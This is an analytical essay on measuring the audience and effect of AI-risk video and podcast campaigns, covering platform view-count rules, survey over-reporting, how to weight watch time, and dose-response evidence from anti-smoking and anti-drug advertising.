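The rules for counting a view changed in 2026 for podcasts on Spotify and for videos on YouTube. YouTube (2026) now counts a view from the first frame in every format, as it has for Shorts, its short vertical videos, since March 2025. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, describes a similar rule on TikTok and Instagram Reels. Podnews' *Spotify redefines a "play"* compares ways of counting podcast audiences, including the download standard from the IAB, a digital advertising trade body.

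| Count | What adds one to it |
|---|---|
| YouTube view, since 24 August 2026 | The first frame plays, even if the viewer only rests a cursor on the thumbnail |
| YouTube engaged view | A click, or playing past the first few seconds |
| TikTok or Reels view | Any start or replay |
| Podcast download (IAB) | Delivery of enough audio for one minute, once per user in 24 hours |
| Apple Podcasts play | Anything above zero seconds, with no limit per user |
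| Spotify podcast play, since June 2026 | 30 seconds, once per user per session |

The same audience can produce very different numbers under these rules. In May 2026, Podnews' weekly show had 2,093 downloads to Apple Podcasts and 3,200 plays there. Some of those downloads may never have been played. When US radio lowered the minimum listening time for counting someone as a listener from five minutes to three, its reported audience grew by 23%.

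YouTube did not recalculate old totals, according to PPC Land, so a video uploaded before 24 August now has a view count that mixes two definitions. YouTube never published the old minimum watch time, so outsiders cannot convert new views into old ones. The 30 seconds that many people quote comes from its advertising rules. The view counts for the two 80,000 Hours films predate the change, so they are not comparable with the count for a film released this autumn.

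The change can also inflate estimates of viewer-minutes. Suppose a 20-minute video has 100,000 engaged views, which last a third of its length on average, and 50,000 five-second plays from people whose cursors passed over the thumbnail. People watched for about 670,000 minutes, but an outsider who multiplies the public count of 150,000 by a third of the length gets a million minutes. Channel owners can avoid this error by multiplying the average view duration, which YouTube still calculates from engaged views, by the number of engaged views instead of the public count.

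Short clips had this problem earlier. Trazzi's most viewed TikTok clip has 1.4 million views, but only 18% of viewers, about 250,000, were still watching at the halfway point. About 11,000 people followed his account after seeing it.

### Paid views and missing likes

Ads add to YouTube's public view count under separate rules. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* distinguishes the views an advertiser pays for from the views shown under the video. A skippable ad longer than 30 seconds gets a billable view when someone watches 30 seconds or clicks. Ads that viewers can't skip add to the public count without generating billable views, and an ad in Shorts adds a public view as soon as it starts. These rules date from before August, and PPC Land found that YouTube had since changed how it counts public ad views without describing the new test.

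Paid views distort results most when an evaluator uses them to estimate watch time. Trazzi pointed out that the result then just reflects the price of advertising. Abramovitch and Chen used a price of three cents a view for YouTube promotion. At that price, an evaluator who assumes each viewer watches a third of a 90-minute podcast would estimate 1,000 viewer-minutes per dollar. If each paid view lasts 15 seconds, the true figure is about 8.

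A low ratio of likes to views, such as the 0.25% that made Trazzi suspicious of one podcast episode, can reveal paid views. But the ratio has been harder to interpret since August. A video with 4,000 likes and 100,000 engaged views has a ratio of 4%, and 60,000 accidental plays would lower it to 2.5% without any advertising. Channel owners can now split views, likes and comments into paid and organic traffic, so a funder who sees a suspiciously low ratio should ask for that split before drawing conclusions.

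### How platforms estimate people

YouTube gives channel owners an estimate of unique viewers that tries to count someone who watches on both a phone and a computer only once. For Shorts, it uses only engaged views. According to YouTube's *Understand your unique viewers data*, each estimate can cover at most 90 days, so no single estimate covers a year-long grant. Adding four consecutive estimates would count a viewer who returns each quarter four times. The same tool shows average views per viewer, which is the frequency. When Chen discussed diminishing returns with commenters, he wrote that there was no data on whether viewers were unique. That was true of the public figures he and Abramovitch had collected, but creators could have sent him YouTube's estimates.

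Counting the viewers of a shared television requires a different estimate. In an example from PPC Land's *YouTube estimates three TV viewers where analytics counted one device*, a household of three watches a video twice, which gives six "co-viewed" views and a unique reach of three. YouTube has not explained how it estimates the number of people watching. Tubefilter's *YouTube wants creators to pitch brands with guesstimated TV co-viewership stats* reports that, when asked, the company pointed to a video that doesn't address the question.

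YouTube also sorts each channel's monthly audience into three groups:

- New viewers are watching the channel for the first time. The group also takes in people who use a private browser, have deleted their history or have stayed away for more than a year.
- Casual viewers have watched at least once a month in one to five months of the past year.
- Regular viewers have done so in more than six months of the past year.

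Regular viewers can make up less than 1% of the audience, especially on new channels and those that mostly post Shorts. The definition works poorly for a channel that releases two long films a year, since someone who watches both on release day counts as casual. "New" viewers may already know the subject, because the label only means they are new to the channel. A devoted Species subscriber counts as new the first time they watch AI in Context.

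TikTok also reports unique and returning viewers, but it infers their age, gender and location with predictive models, according to *TikTok analytics for newbies*, a software vendor's guide. This weakens Trazzi's case for giving his TikTok audience more weight because of its age and location. *Understanding podcast statistics* explains that podcast "listeners" under the IAB standard are devices, so someone who listens on a phone and a laptop can count as two.

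No platform shows a creator how many different people several channels reach in total. YouTube and TikTok show creators which other accounts their viewers watch, so a creator may suspect that audiences overlap but can't calculate by how much. A podcast industry group has proposed a common audience measure that counts unique users with at least one 30-second play (Sounds Profitable, *AMP Task Force Introduces Cross-Platform Alternative to the Podcast “Download”*). But a person who listens on Spotify and watches on YouTube would presumably still be counted twice.

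### Asking people what they saw

A survey can avoid the overlap problem by asking each person about every channel, provided people know what they have watched. If 3% of a representative sample of a country's 200 million adults have seen a film, its reach is six million people.

Prior (2009) tested that assumption on American television news in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*. Respondents to a large election survey run throughout 2000 reported how many of the past seven days they had watched the national network news. Prior converted each answer to a daily probability (two days became 2/7) and multiplied the average by the voting-age population. This implied an audience of 85 to 110 million a day for most of the year. Nielsen, which meters television sets in a sample of homes, estimated 30 to 35 million.

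The threefold exaggeration matters mainly because it was uneven across age groups. People aged 55 and over reported about twice as much viewing as Nielsen measured, while those aged 18 to 34 reported more than eight times as much. About 35% of the younger group said they had watched on a given day, against less than 5% in Nielsen's data. Prior concluded that a typical person under 35 who reported watching on five days had probably seen fewer newscasts than a typical person over 55 who reported three.

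In a companion paper, *Improving media effects research through better measurement* (2009), Prior traced the error to poor memory and bad guesses, and apparently not to respondents trying to look good. People who can't recall each occasion rely on reasoning such as "I find politics interesting, so I must watch the news a lot." Answers improved when the survey included information about how common news viewing was in the population.

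Newer data show the same pattern for television. Konitzer, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Estimates of News Consumption from Survey and Passively Collected Behavioral Data*, counted anyone who watched six minutes in a row as a viewer. A Pew survey's weekly audience for Fox News was still 3.5 times as large as the metered audience in any week of 2019. But for total time on social media, surveys gave lower figures than the logs. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a study of 495 adolescents, also found slight under-reporting. Their phones recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use, while they estimated 1.44. Averages this close can hide large individual errors. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time were within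 5% of the logged time.

False memories are an especially large problem when measuring the reach of AI risk campaigns, because few people have usually seen them. Suppose 2% of adults saw a film and all of them remember it, while 5% of everyone else wrongly believe they saw it. The reach measured by a survey will be 6.9%, and most of the people who say yes will be mistaken. Including films that don't exist in a recognition test can correct part of this error. The guesswork Prior described causes a subtler one. Someone who already worries about AI may assume they have seen a warning about it, and the film will then appear to have caused a worry they already had.

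### Discounting the regulars

Dickens wanted the ranking of AI safety channels to account for how much of their viewing was "preaching to the converted", and he proposed two ways to estimate this from data that creators already have. One compares each video's views with the channel's usual number. If a channel's videos routinely get 10,000 views each, most of those views probably come from the same people, so an evaluator should discount them. If one video then gets 100,000 views, the evaluator counts the extra 90,000 as different people. For a channel with nine ordinary videos and one such hit, this method reduces 190,000 views to about 100,000 people.

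The assumption behind the norm is doubtful for channels that depend on recommendations. If fewer than 1% of monthly viewers are regulars, a steady 10,000 views could come from a largely different 10,000 people each time. A creator could also score well under the rule by buying 90,000 views. And a new channel has no norm to exceed, as was the case for the first 80,000 Hours film. The second film got far fewer views than the first, yet it may have reached many people who had missed the first.

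Dickens's other proposal is to discount views from existing subscribers, count all other views in full, and perhaps give extra credit for views that lead to a new subscription. If a subscriber's view counts a quarter as much as anyone else's, a video with 100,000 views, 70% of them from subscribers, scores 47,500, while one with 60,000 views, 20% of them from subscribers, scores 51,000. The first video would score higher if a subscriber's view counted more than about 31% as much as a non-subscriber's, so the size of the discount needs some justification beyond intuition. YouTube's split between new and returning viewers would probably work better than subscriptions, since many people subscribe to channels they no longer watch.

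Abramovitch doubted that regular viewers' time should count for less, because he thought people often needed one to three years with the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, before they made a major career change. Another commenter would prefer 20 million 25-second views of The Inside View to 500,000 30-minute views of The Cognitive Revolution, although the clips would yield only 8.3 million minutes against 15 million. He reasoned that many of the podcast's viewers were already taking action or watching for entertainment, while a TikTok user might never see anything else on AI safety. Both positions are reasonable, because a campaign to introduce the subject should discount regulars heavily, while one that recruits researchers probably should not.

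### AI risk among everything else about AI

People who are new to AI risk have usually come across AI before. *Memes > Doom*, a 2026 analysis of roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from that year, gives some idea of what else people see. It searched for keywords linked to positive or negative views of AI, transcribed the videos and used language models to sort them by stance and topic, with checks against samples that people had reviewed. The videos had more than two billion views in total. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos that opposed it by about three to one.

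Weighted by views, existential risk made up 8% of the opposing material, compared with 22% for creative theft, 19% for deepfakes and misinformation, and 13% each for job losses and general hatred of AI. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for about 2% of the total, or about 40 million views, only four or five times as many as the *AI 2027* film alone drew in 2025. Many of the most popular existential risk videos were clips of well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns about AI, so funded campaigns may account for only part of this category.

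The three-to-one ratio depends heavily on what counts as embracing AI. The largest group on that side, at 43%, is memes and visual effects such as dancing pandas. One reader objected that using AI to make a joke is weak evidence of what anyone thinks of it. Without that group, the ratio drops to about 1.7 to one. Another reader noted that view counts include people who scroll past or watch in irritation, and that a video full of hostile comments about "AI slop" still counted as positive.

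## How the effect grows with the amount watched

Counting people gives everyone the same weight however long they watched, while counting minutes gives someone who watched for an hour 360 times the weight of someone who watched for ten seconds. Dickens and Abramovitch both thought the right weighting was somewhere between the two. But Dickens, who thought the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first, put it much closer to counting people than Abramovitch did.

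### Turning the dispute into numbers

A simple formula covers most of the positions:

value = viewers × minutes^a

If a is 1, value grows in proportion to minutes watched. If a is 0.5, a person has to watch four times as long to get twice the value.

Kaufman offered a test case. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch thought he might agree, but he was fairly sure he would take 5 to 6 million hour-long viewers over the 100 million. An hour is 30 times as long as two minutes, so the two audiences are equally valuable when 30^a equals 100 million divided by the number of hour-long viewers. At 5.5 million, that ratio is 18.2:

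a = ln 18.2 ÷ ln 30 = 0.85

Abramovitch preferred the hour-long audience at that size, so his value of a is about 0.85 or more. He hesitated at 4 million, so it is no more than about 0.95. Kaufman's preference implies only that a is below 0.95, so the two could hold the same view. Dickens's view is much further from theirs, because the logarithm of minutes felt about right to him.

| How value grows | Hour-long viewers needed to match 100 million two-minute viewers | Value of the 100th minute compared with the first |
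|---|---|---|
| In proportion to minutes (a = 1) | 3.3 million | 100% |
| a = 0.85 | 5.6 million | 43% |
| a = 0.5 | 18.3 million | 5% |
| ln(1 + minutes) | 26.7 million | 1.4% |

Anyone who proposes a logarithmic curve also has to specify its time scale, which determines how soon the returns begin to diminish. The curve ln(1 + seconds) requires 59 million hour-long viewers, while a version that counts in ten-minute blocks requires only 9 million.

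Changing *a* can reverse the ranking of channels. In the original data, Trazzi's TikTok clips got 217 views per dollar, lasting about 36 seconds each, and AI in Context got 36 views per dollar, lasting about 9.4 minutes each. If *a* is 0.85, AI in Context delivers 1.7 times as much value per dollar as the clips. If *a* is 0.5, the clips deliver 1.5 times as much as AI in Context. The two tie when *a* is about 0.65.

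This comparison treats every view as average in length, which is accurate only if value is proportional to minutes. With the curve ln(1 + minutes), one person who watches for 1 minute and another who watches for 19 have a combined value of 3.7, but two people who each watch for the average of 10 minutes have a combined value of 4.8. Dickens noticed this problem and suggested using the number of viewers in each band of watch time. Repeat viewing causes a larger error. If one person watches five ten-minute videos, the value is 3.9 when the curve is applied to all 50 minutes together and 12 when it is applied to each video separately.

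Abramovitch defended his position by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video shorter than a minute, as opposed to a 100-minute podcast or a book that takes 1,000 minutes to read. But if short exposures achieve almost nothing and long ones a great deal, value must at first grow faster than minutes, whereas his exponent of 0.85 means it always grows more slowly. Another commenter replied that practically nobody acts after any single video. He thought a clip was valuable because it leads the platform to recommend more videos on the subject, in which case some of the value of the later viewing should be credited to the clip.

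Messinger had a different reason to doubt that minutes are interchangeable. Viewers may need a whole story to come away with a clear idea of the subject, and some stories take 20 minutes and others 45. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi argued that understanding the case for AI safety takes a lot of repeated exposure, as he had found with *AI 2027*. Both arguments suggest that the early minutes may have little effect until later ones build on them.

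### Four possible shapes

A dose-response curve shows how the size of an effect depends on the amount of exposure. Four shapes cover the positions in this dispute:

- **Linear:** every additional minute adds the same amount.
- **Concave:** every additional minute adds less than the one before.
- **S-shaped:** the first minutes add little, the middle ones add most, and the last ones add little again.
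- **Threshold:** nothing happens below a certain dose, and the full effect appears above it.

The table gives an example of each between 0 and 60 minutes, with effects as a percentage of the effect of a full hour. The concave example uses the square root of the minutes watched, the S-shaped one uses minutes⁴ ÷ (minutes⁴ + 30⁴), and the threshold is 30 minutes.

| Shape | Sketch | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
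|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ▁▂▃▄▅▆▇█ | 3% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Concave | ▃▄▅▆▆▇▇█ | 18% | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| S-shaped | ▁▁▂▄▆▇██ | 0% | 6% | 53% | 100% |
| Threshold | ▁▁▁█████ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a funder can buy 60,000 minutes of viewing, either as 1,000 people watching for an hour each or as 4,000 people watching for 15 minutes each. With the linear curve, both options have the same total effect. With the concave curve, the larger audience produces twice the total effect of the smaller one. With the S-shaped curve, it produces a quarter as much, and with the threshold it produces none.

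### Anti-smoking campaigns

No one has published a dose-response curve for AI risk videos, but health researchers have estimated such curves for television campaigns for decades. They usually measure the dose in gross rating points (GRPs). For a 30-second advertisement, 1,000 GRPs equal an average of ten exposures, or five minutes of viewing, per person in the target audience.

The American "truth" campaign against teenage smoking went national in February 2000 with advertisements attacking the tobacco industry. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates social programmes, describes two evaluations led by Matthew Farrelly. The first (2005) used an annual survey of about 50,000 school students from 1997 to 2002. Farrelly's team matched each school to its television market's total exposure to the campaign since the launch, measured in gross rating points (GRPs), and compared smoking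 across 210 markets.

Smoking among these students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The team estimated that without the campaign it would have fallen only to 19.6%, so the campaign accounted for about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. There was little sign of an effect in spring 2000, a few months after the launch, but it was clear by 2001.

The second evaluation (2009) followed 8,904 young people for several years. Each additional 10,000 GRPs, or 100 exposures per person, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. Both evaluations controlled for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but they counted the years before the launch as zero exposure. Any other national change that began around 2000 could therefore have inflated the campaign's apparent effect. A later study, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored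 Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns*, used data from 2002 to 2017 and found no link between exposure in the last year of school and starting to smoke by age 19 or 20.

Studies of adults have found small effects from each month's anti-smoking advertising. *Impact of tobacco control policies and mass media campaigns* (Wakefield, Durkin and colleagues, 2008) compared monthly smoking rates in Australia from 1995 to 2006 with the gross rating points (GRPs) broadcast each month, controlling for cigarette prices and other policies. About 390 GRPs a month, or nearly four exposures per person, lowered the smoking rate by 0.3 percentage points.

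*Effectiveness of tobacco control television advertising in changing tobacco use in England* (Sims, Salway and colleagues, 2014) found a similar result for 2002 to 2009. An additional 400 GRPs in a month was associated with 3% lower odds of smoking two months later (the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 5% reduction to almost no reduction. The researchers attributed 0.5 percentage points of the 3.7-point fall in smoking over the whole period to television advertising.

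Other results are weaker still. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a 2012 systematic review, lists an American study in which 12.9% of smokers quit where television exposure was above 1,218 GRPs, compared with 11.0% where it was lower. Each additional 5,000 GRPs was associated with an estimated gain of 10%, but the confidence interval included no effect. The review also includes a Dutch campaign that ran for four months spread over two years, and the people it targeted were no more likely to quit.

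### What the Tips campaign shows about the curve

The best evidence on the shape of the curve comes from Tips From Former Smokers, a campaign that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began in 2012. In its advertisements, former smokers describe living with diseases that smoking caused. *Association Between Media Doses of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Patel and colleagues, 2018) combined nearly 23,000 responses from seven surveys of smokers and people who had recently quit. It compared each person's answers with the GRPs their local television market had received in the previous quarter.

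| GRPs in the quarter | Average minutes per person | Predicted share who tried to quit in the past three months | Gain from the last 1,000 GRPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3% | |
| 1,000 | 5 | 37.6% | 4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 39.5% | 1.9 points |
| 3,000 | 15 | 40.9% | 1.4 points |

The researchers used the square root of GRPs in their model, so each additional thousand GRPs necessarily adds less than the one before. Any square-root curve that gains 4.3 points from the first thousand will gain about 1.8 from the second and 1.4 from the third, so the later figures are not separate findings. Statistical tests favoured the square root over a straight line, but the researchers did not report testing an S-shaped curve. Some earlier studies, including one in Australia, found that a straight line fitted best.

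Davis, Patel and colleagues also divided the doses into bands, which come closer to showing the shape directly. Compared with fewer than 200 GRPs, the odds of trying to quit were higher by:

- 8% at 200 to 399 GRPs
- 13% at 400 to 599 GRPs
- 19% at 600 to 799 GRPs
- 27% at 800 GRPs or more

The estimates rise steadily from band to band, with no sign of a threshold. Only the top two bands were statistically significant, but this doesn't show that advertising has no effect below 600 GRPs, because the confidence intervals for the two lower bands are wide enough to include either no effect or a larger one than the estimate.

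Some other evidence points to a threshold. White, Durkin and colleagues, in *What is the role of tobacco control advertising intensity and duration*, studied Australian students aged 12 to 17 in surveys held every three years from 1993 to 2008. They found less smoking only above a cumulative dose of about 5,800 rating points, or 58 exposures per student. A dose of 400 points a month was enough only if the advertising was continuous.

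Reviews often give advice that implies a minimum dose. Tobacco in Australia, a regularly updated reference work, concludes that campaigns need sufficient intensity and duration to affect a whole population. The US Surgeon General's 2024 report, as quoted by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, recommends "sufficient ongoing duration and dose". This is sensible advice for a health department, but a small campaign can have an effect that researchers can't detect. The advice would also hold if the effect grew in proportion to the amount watched, with no minimum.

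### A trial that tripled the dose

Markets that receive more advertising may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the CDC bought more advertising in places with high smoking rates. In 2013 it avoided this problem by choosing the markets for additional advertising at random. *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?* (Davis, Shafer and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The national campaign aimed to deliver about 800 GRPs in every market. The CDC excluded the 20 largest television markets because of their cost, grouped the other 190 by income, education and ethnicity, and randomly chose 67 to receive another 1,600 GRPs. The average person in those 67 markets would see about 12 minutes of advertising over three months, compared with 4 minutes elsewhere.

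In the markets with the higher dose, 38.8% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% in the standard markets. The gap was much larger among African-Americans, at 50.9% against 31.8%. Non-smokers in the higher-dose markets were also more likely to talk to family or friends about the dangers of smoking, at 43.1% against 35.7%.

The trial is strong evidence that more advertising produced more attempts to quit, but it reveals little about the shape of the curve. From 800 to 2,400 GRPs, the square-root model predicts a gain of about 3 points and the straight-line model about 5. The actual gain was 3.9 points. A trial needs at least three well-separated doses to distinguish a straight line from a curve, and this one had two. The data behind the square-root model also include the trial markets, so the two results are not fully independent.

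### More advertising and no benefit

The US government spent nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004 on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which aimed mainly to keep young people from using marijuana. *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Hornik, Maklan and colleagues, 2003) reports that the campaign bought enough advertising for the average young person to encounter 2.5 advertisements a week from September 1999 to June 2003, or about 500 over the whole period. That weekly rate equals about 3,250 GRPs a quarter, more than any market received from Tips, although it includes radio, print and other media while the Tips figure covers only television.

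The share of young people who recalled seeing specific campaign advertisements on television every week rose from 37% in 2000 to 76% in 2003. A funder looking only at exposure or recall would have considered the campaign a success.

*The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises the full evaluation. Interviewers surveyed 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 and interviewed them again up to three times, finishing in June 2004. They played recent advertisements on a laptop and asked how often each person had seen or heard them. Marijuana use did not fall, and it was no lower among those who had seen more advertisements.

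Some results suggested harm. Among young people who had never used marijuana, 82.3% of those who saw fewer than 4 advertisements a month said in the next round that they would definitely avoid it, compared with 78.4% of those who saw 12 or more. Greater exposure in the third round also predicted a slight increase in first use by the fourth, although the confidence interval reached zero.

This evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the campaign failed to help. The researchers measured exposure by asking people what they remembered, and teenagers already curious about marijuana may have paid more attention to advertisements about it. The researchers adjusted for earlier answers and many other differences but could not randomise who saw the campaign. Most of their analyses found no effect in either direction.

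Hornik and Jacobsohn offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. The advertisements may have added too little, since they amounted to only about a minute a week and young people already heard similar warnings at school and at home. So many warnings may also have made marijuana use seem common. The small dose seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Tips appeared to work with about five minutes in a whole quarter. The message is a more likely cause. In late 2002 the campaign switched to advertisements about the harms of marijuana, tested them more strictly and aimed them at older teenagers, but Hornik and colleagues still found no benefit for young people by mid-2003.

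The campaign's separate advertisements for parents had better results, with evidence of some benefit on four of five measures, including talking to their children about drugs. The children themselves did not benefit. The campaign's successor, Above the Influence, may also have done better. *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) compared 210 media markets and linked higher exposure to less marijuana use among eighth-grade girls, one of several groups it examined.

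The same exposure to different anti-smoking campaigns also had different effects. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* compared "truth" with "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign by the tobacco company Philip Morris. Young people who recalled "truth" were more likely to hold anti-smoking beliefs later, whether or not they had been at high risk of smoking. Those at high risk who recalled "Think. Don't Smoke" were no more likely to hold such beliefs. Each message therefore needs its own curve of effect against exposure, which may be flat for some messages.

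### One person's dose and a population's dose

GRPs describe the average dose for a population, while Dickens and Abramovitch disagree about the effect of the minutes one person watches. The Tips trial shows how the two differ. Tripling the dose raised the share of smokers who recalled the television campaign from 75.0% to 87.2%. If recall is a fair guide to reach, the average smoker who saw the campaign saw about 11 advertisements at the standard dose and 28 at the higher one. Most of the additional advertising went to people who had already seen some. The negative binomial model with k at 0.5 fits this pattern well, predicting a reach of 76% at the standard dose and 86% at the higher one.

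These figures also allow a rough test of whether only the first exposure matters. On the square-root curve, the standard dose adds about 3.8 points to the share of smokers who try to quit, or 5 extra attempts for every 100 smokers reached. If repeat exposures had no effect, reaching another 12 in every 100 smokers would add only about 0.6 points. The trial found an increase of 3.9 points, so repetition probably accounts for most of it. But the trial's margin of error is wide, and chance could explain some of the difference.

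A population's curve also tends to be straighter than an individual's. If each person responded fully to the first advertisement and ignored the rest, each person's curve would be flat after one exposure, but the population's would keep rising as long as some advertisements reached new people. So if the square-root curve is right for Tips, the exponent for an individual smoker is probably 0.5 or lower, which is closer to Dickens's view than to Abramovitch's.

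The *AI 2027* film, by contrast, gave a large dose to a small part of the population. Its 84 million minutes of viewing equal 168 million showings of a 30-second advertisement. Even if all its viewers had been among the roughly 265 million adults in the United States, that would be only 63 GRPs, about as much as the anti-drug campaign bought in two days. But the average view lasted 9.4 minutes, as long as about 19 advertisements. A national survey would probably not detect the film's effect, even if the film strongly influenced the people who watched it.

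Online advertising can also repeat a message to people who already know it. In three large markets where the CDC bought about 1,600 GRPs of additional digital video, including on YouTube, only 2.3% of respondents had seen the Tips advertisements online and nowhere else. Davis, Shafer and colleagues estimated that the additional digital video raised awareness of Tips by 6.6 points, at $440,000 a point, while additional television advertising raised it by 8.6 points, at $1 million a point. The digital estimate is uncertain because the CDC had not chosen the three markets at random, the survey included only 578 smokers there, and the gain was not statistically significant.

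### How much carries over to AI risk

Smoking is unusually well suited to this kind of research. Smokers know that campaigns are meant to get them to quit, and in the Tips data about a third appear to try in any three months without a campaign. An advertisement may only have to prompt an attempt that a smoker was already considering. Someone who has just learned about AI risk has no equally obvious next step, and people may need more exposure to a campaign for a new kind of action before any of them respond.

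Researchers can also measure smoking with the same question year after year. Even so, they need very large samples to detect effects as small as 0.3 percentage points. Wakefield et al. (2014) analysed 299,287 interviews in *Tobacco control policies and smoking prevalence in Australia*, a follow-up to the earlier Australian study. Few AI risk projects could afford even two surveys of 10,000 people each, which could not reliably detect a change of less than about one percentage point in a smoking rate of 25%.

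The smoking campaigns that worked also lasted for years, while a film may be most viewers' only contact with its message. The effects of a campaign may fade after it ends. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, found that teenage smoking in Florida was still falling in 2004, after the state's original "truth" campaign had ended, but had risen again by 2006 among those aged 16 and over. The study had no comparison state, so the rise may have had other causes.

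Returns should diminish more slowly within a longer AI risk video than across repeated showings of an advertisement, because later minutes of a video usually add something new. The exponent of 0.5 from Tips may therefore be too low for these videos. The novelty of the subject may also increase their effect. American teenagers had heard many warnings about drugs before the anti-drug campaign began, whereas existential risk accounts for only about 2% of views in the sample of AI videos on YouTube and TikTok.

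State advertising campaigns about AI are the closest match to the health campaigns. The Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human began in five states, so its dose varies by place. If the $1.2 million for North Carolina bought exposures at 3 to 7 cents each, the range from YouTube promotion to the Super Bowl, the state's roughly 8.5 million adults would each see an advertisement 2 to 5 times on average. That is about 200 to 470 GRPs in total, well below the 800 to 1,200 a quarter that the CDC recommends for anti-smoking campaigns. At doses that low, a small effect could not be told apart from none even in the Tips data, so finding no change in a North Carolina survey would not show that the message had failed.

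## Repetition and wear-out

Advertisers call the stage at which repeating a message adds to its effect "wear-in", and the later stage, at which another exposure adds nothing or does harm, "wear-out". An exposure that adds nothing wastes the money spent on it, and a harmful one also undoes part of what earlier spending achieved. At two to five exposures each, few people in North Carolina would see FLI's advertisements often enough to tire of them, but someone who watches every retelling of *AI 2027* might well tire of the story.

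### Familiarity and tedium

Psychologists often explain the two stages with Daniel Berlyne's two-factor account, proposed in 1970. A new message takes effort to follow, and hearing it again makes it easier and more comfortable. Each repetition adds less familiarity than the one before, while tedium keeps building until it outweighs the benefit of familiarity.

Suppose the first exposure adds 8 units of agreement, each later one adds half as much as the one before, and the tedium of each repeat subtracts 1 unit. Total agreement rises from 8 to 11 to 12, stays at 12 after the fourth exposure and falls to 11.5 after the fifth. If tedium reduces agreement by only a quarter of a unit per repeat, the total peaks at the fifth and sixth exposures. On this account, agreement eventually starts to fall, but the number of exposures before it does can vary.

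Cacioppo and Petty (1979) tested whether people's thoughts also follow this pattern. In their first experiment, people heard a message one, three or five times in a row, or not at all. In the second, according to the university handout *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, 193 students listened to a case for more university funding. Some were told that tuition would not rise, and others that it would rise by $70 a quarter. They rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, then had three minutes to list their thoughts.

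Agreement rose and then fell with repetition in both experiments, whichever position the message took. In the thoughts students listed, objections became rarer with moderate repetition and more common with heavy repetition, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. This suggests that a few hearings gave students time to appreciate the arguments, and that further hearings bored them or made them feel pushed.

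The number of arguments students could recall had almost no relation to how much they agreed, so a funder who surveyed only recall would have missed the turning point in agreement. The experiments can only place that point somewhere from the second hearing to the fourth, because nobody heard the message exactly two or four times. They also used strong arguments, played back to back, which probably bored students sooner than a normal week of viewing would.

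Repeating a message can make people think about it less carefully. Claypool and colleagues (2004) discuss an experiment in which people heard a message against government controls on acid rain up to five times, and examined a familiar message less analytically than a new one. Their own work suggests that the effect depends on personal relevance. Repetition led people to think more carefully about subjects that affected them and less carefully about subjects that didn't. If a clip keeps appearing in the feed of someone indifferent to AI risk, they could come to agree with it without understanding it well.

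### Three exposures or ten

Advertisers have commonly believed that three exposures are ideal, while several laboratory studies have found wear-out anywhere between the third and tenth exposures. Pechmann and Stewart (1988) argued in *Advertising Repetition* that most such contradictions disappear when studies are grouped by their methods and by what they measured. Their review covered recall, comprehension, thoughts, attitudes to the brand and to the advertisement, purchase intentions and actual choices. An advertisement can wear out on one of these measures while still gaining on another.

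*Advertising Repetition*, a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend (2015), found that attitudes in experiments were most favourable at about ten exposures, while recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth. These figures are averages over many products and settings, so they don't mean that a film about AI should reach each person ten times.

The effect of repetition also differed between audiences. According to Zuidgeest, in *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, a marketing blog's summary of the meta-analysis, repetition improved attitudes more when people cared little about the product, while involved people became bored after only a few exposures. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Batra and Ray (1986), attitudes and purchase intentions kept improving with repetition when people were unlikely to think of arguments for or against the advertisement, and levelled off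 when they were likely to. This may be why agreement began to fall so early in the 1979 experiments, since students had good reason to think hard about tuition.

Industry data have produced similar disputes. Blair and Rabuck (1998), in *Advertising Wearin and Wearout*, drew on ten studies with 500 observations. According to Stewart's summary in *Advertising Wearout*, they concluded that an advertisement wears out along a predictable path set by its initial persuasiveness and the gross rating points (GRPs) behind it. Blair and Rabuck worked for a company that tests advertisements, so they had a commercial interest in showing that an early test can predict the rest of a campaign. Stewart attributed their disagreement with another pair of researchers to differences in what each pair measured and how they measured it.

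### When viewers can leave

Participants in laboratory studies have to sit through repeated showings. Craig and colleagues (1976), in *Advertising wearout*, found that people's recall of brand names fell when they saw print advertisements a very large number of times. In a second experiment they controlled for inattention and for irritation at the repetition, and the wear-out disappeared. Much of the loss in recall apparently came from people who had stopped looking.

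*Television commercial wearout* (Calder and Sternthal, 1980) found that repetition made viewers rate both the commercials and the products less favourably, even when the researchers used tactics meant to hold attention.

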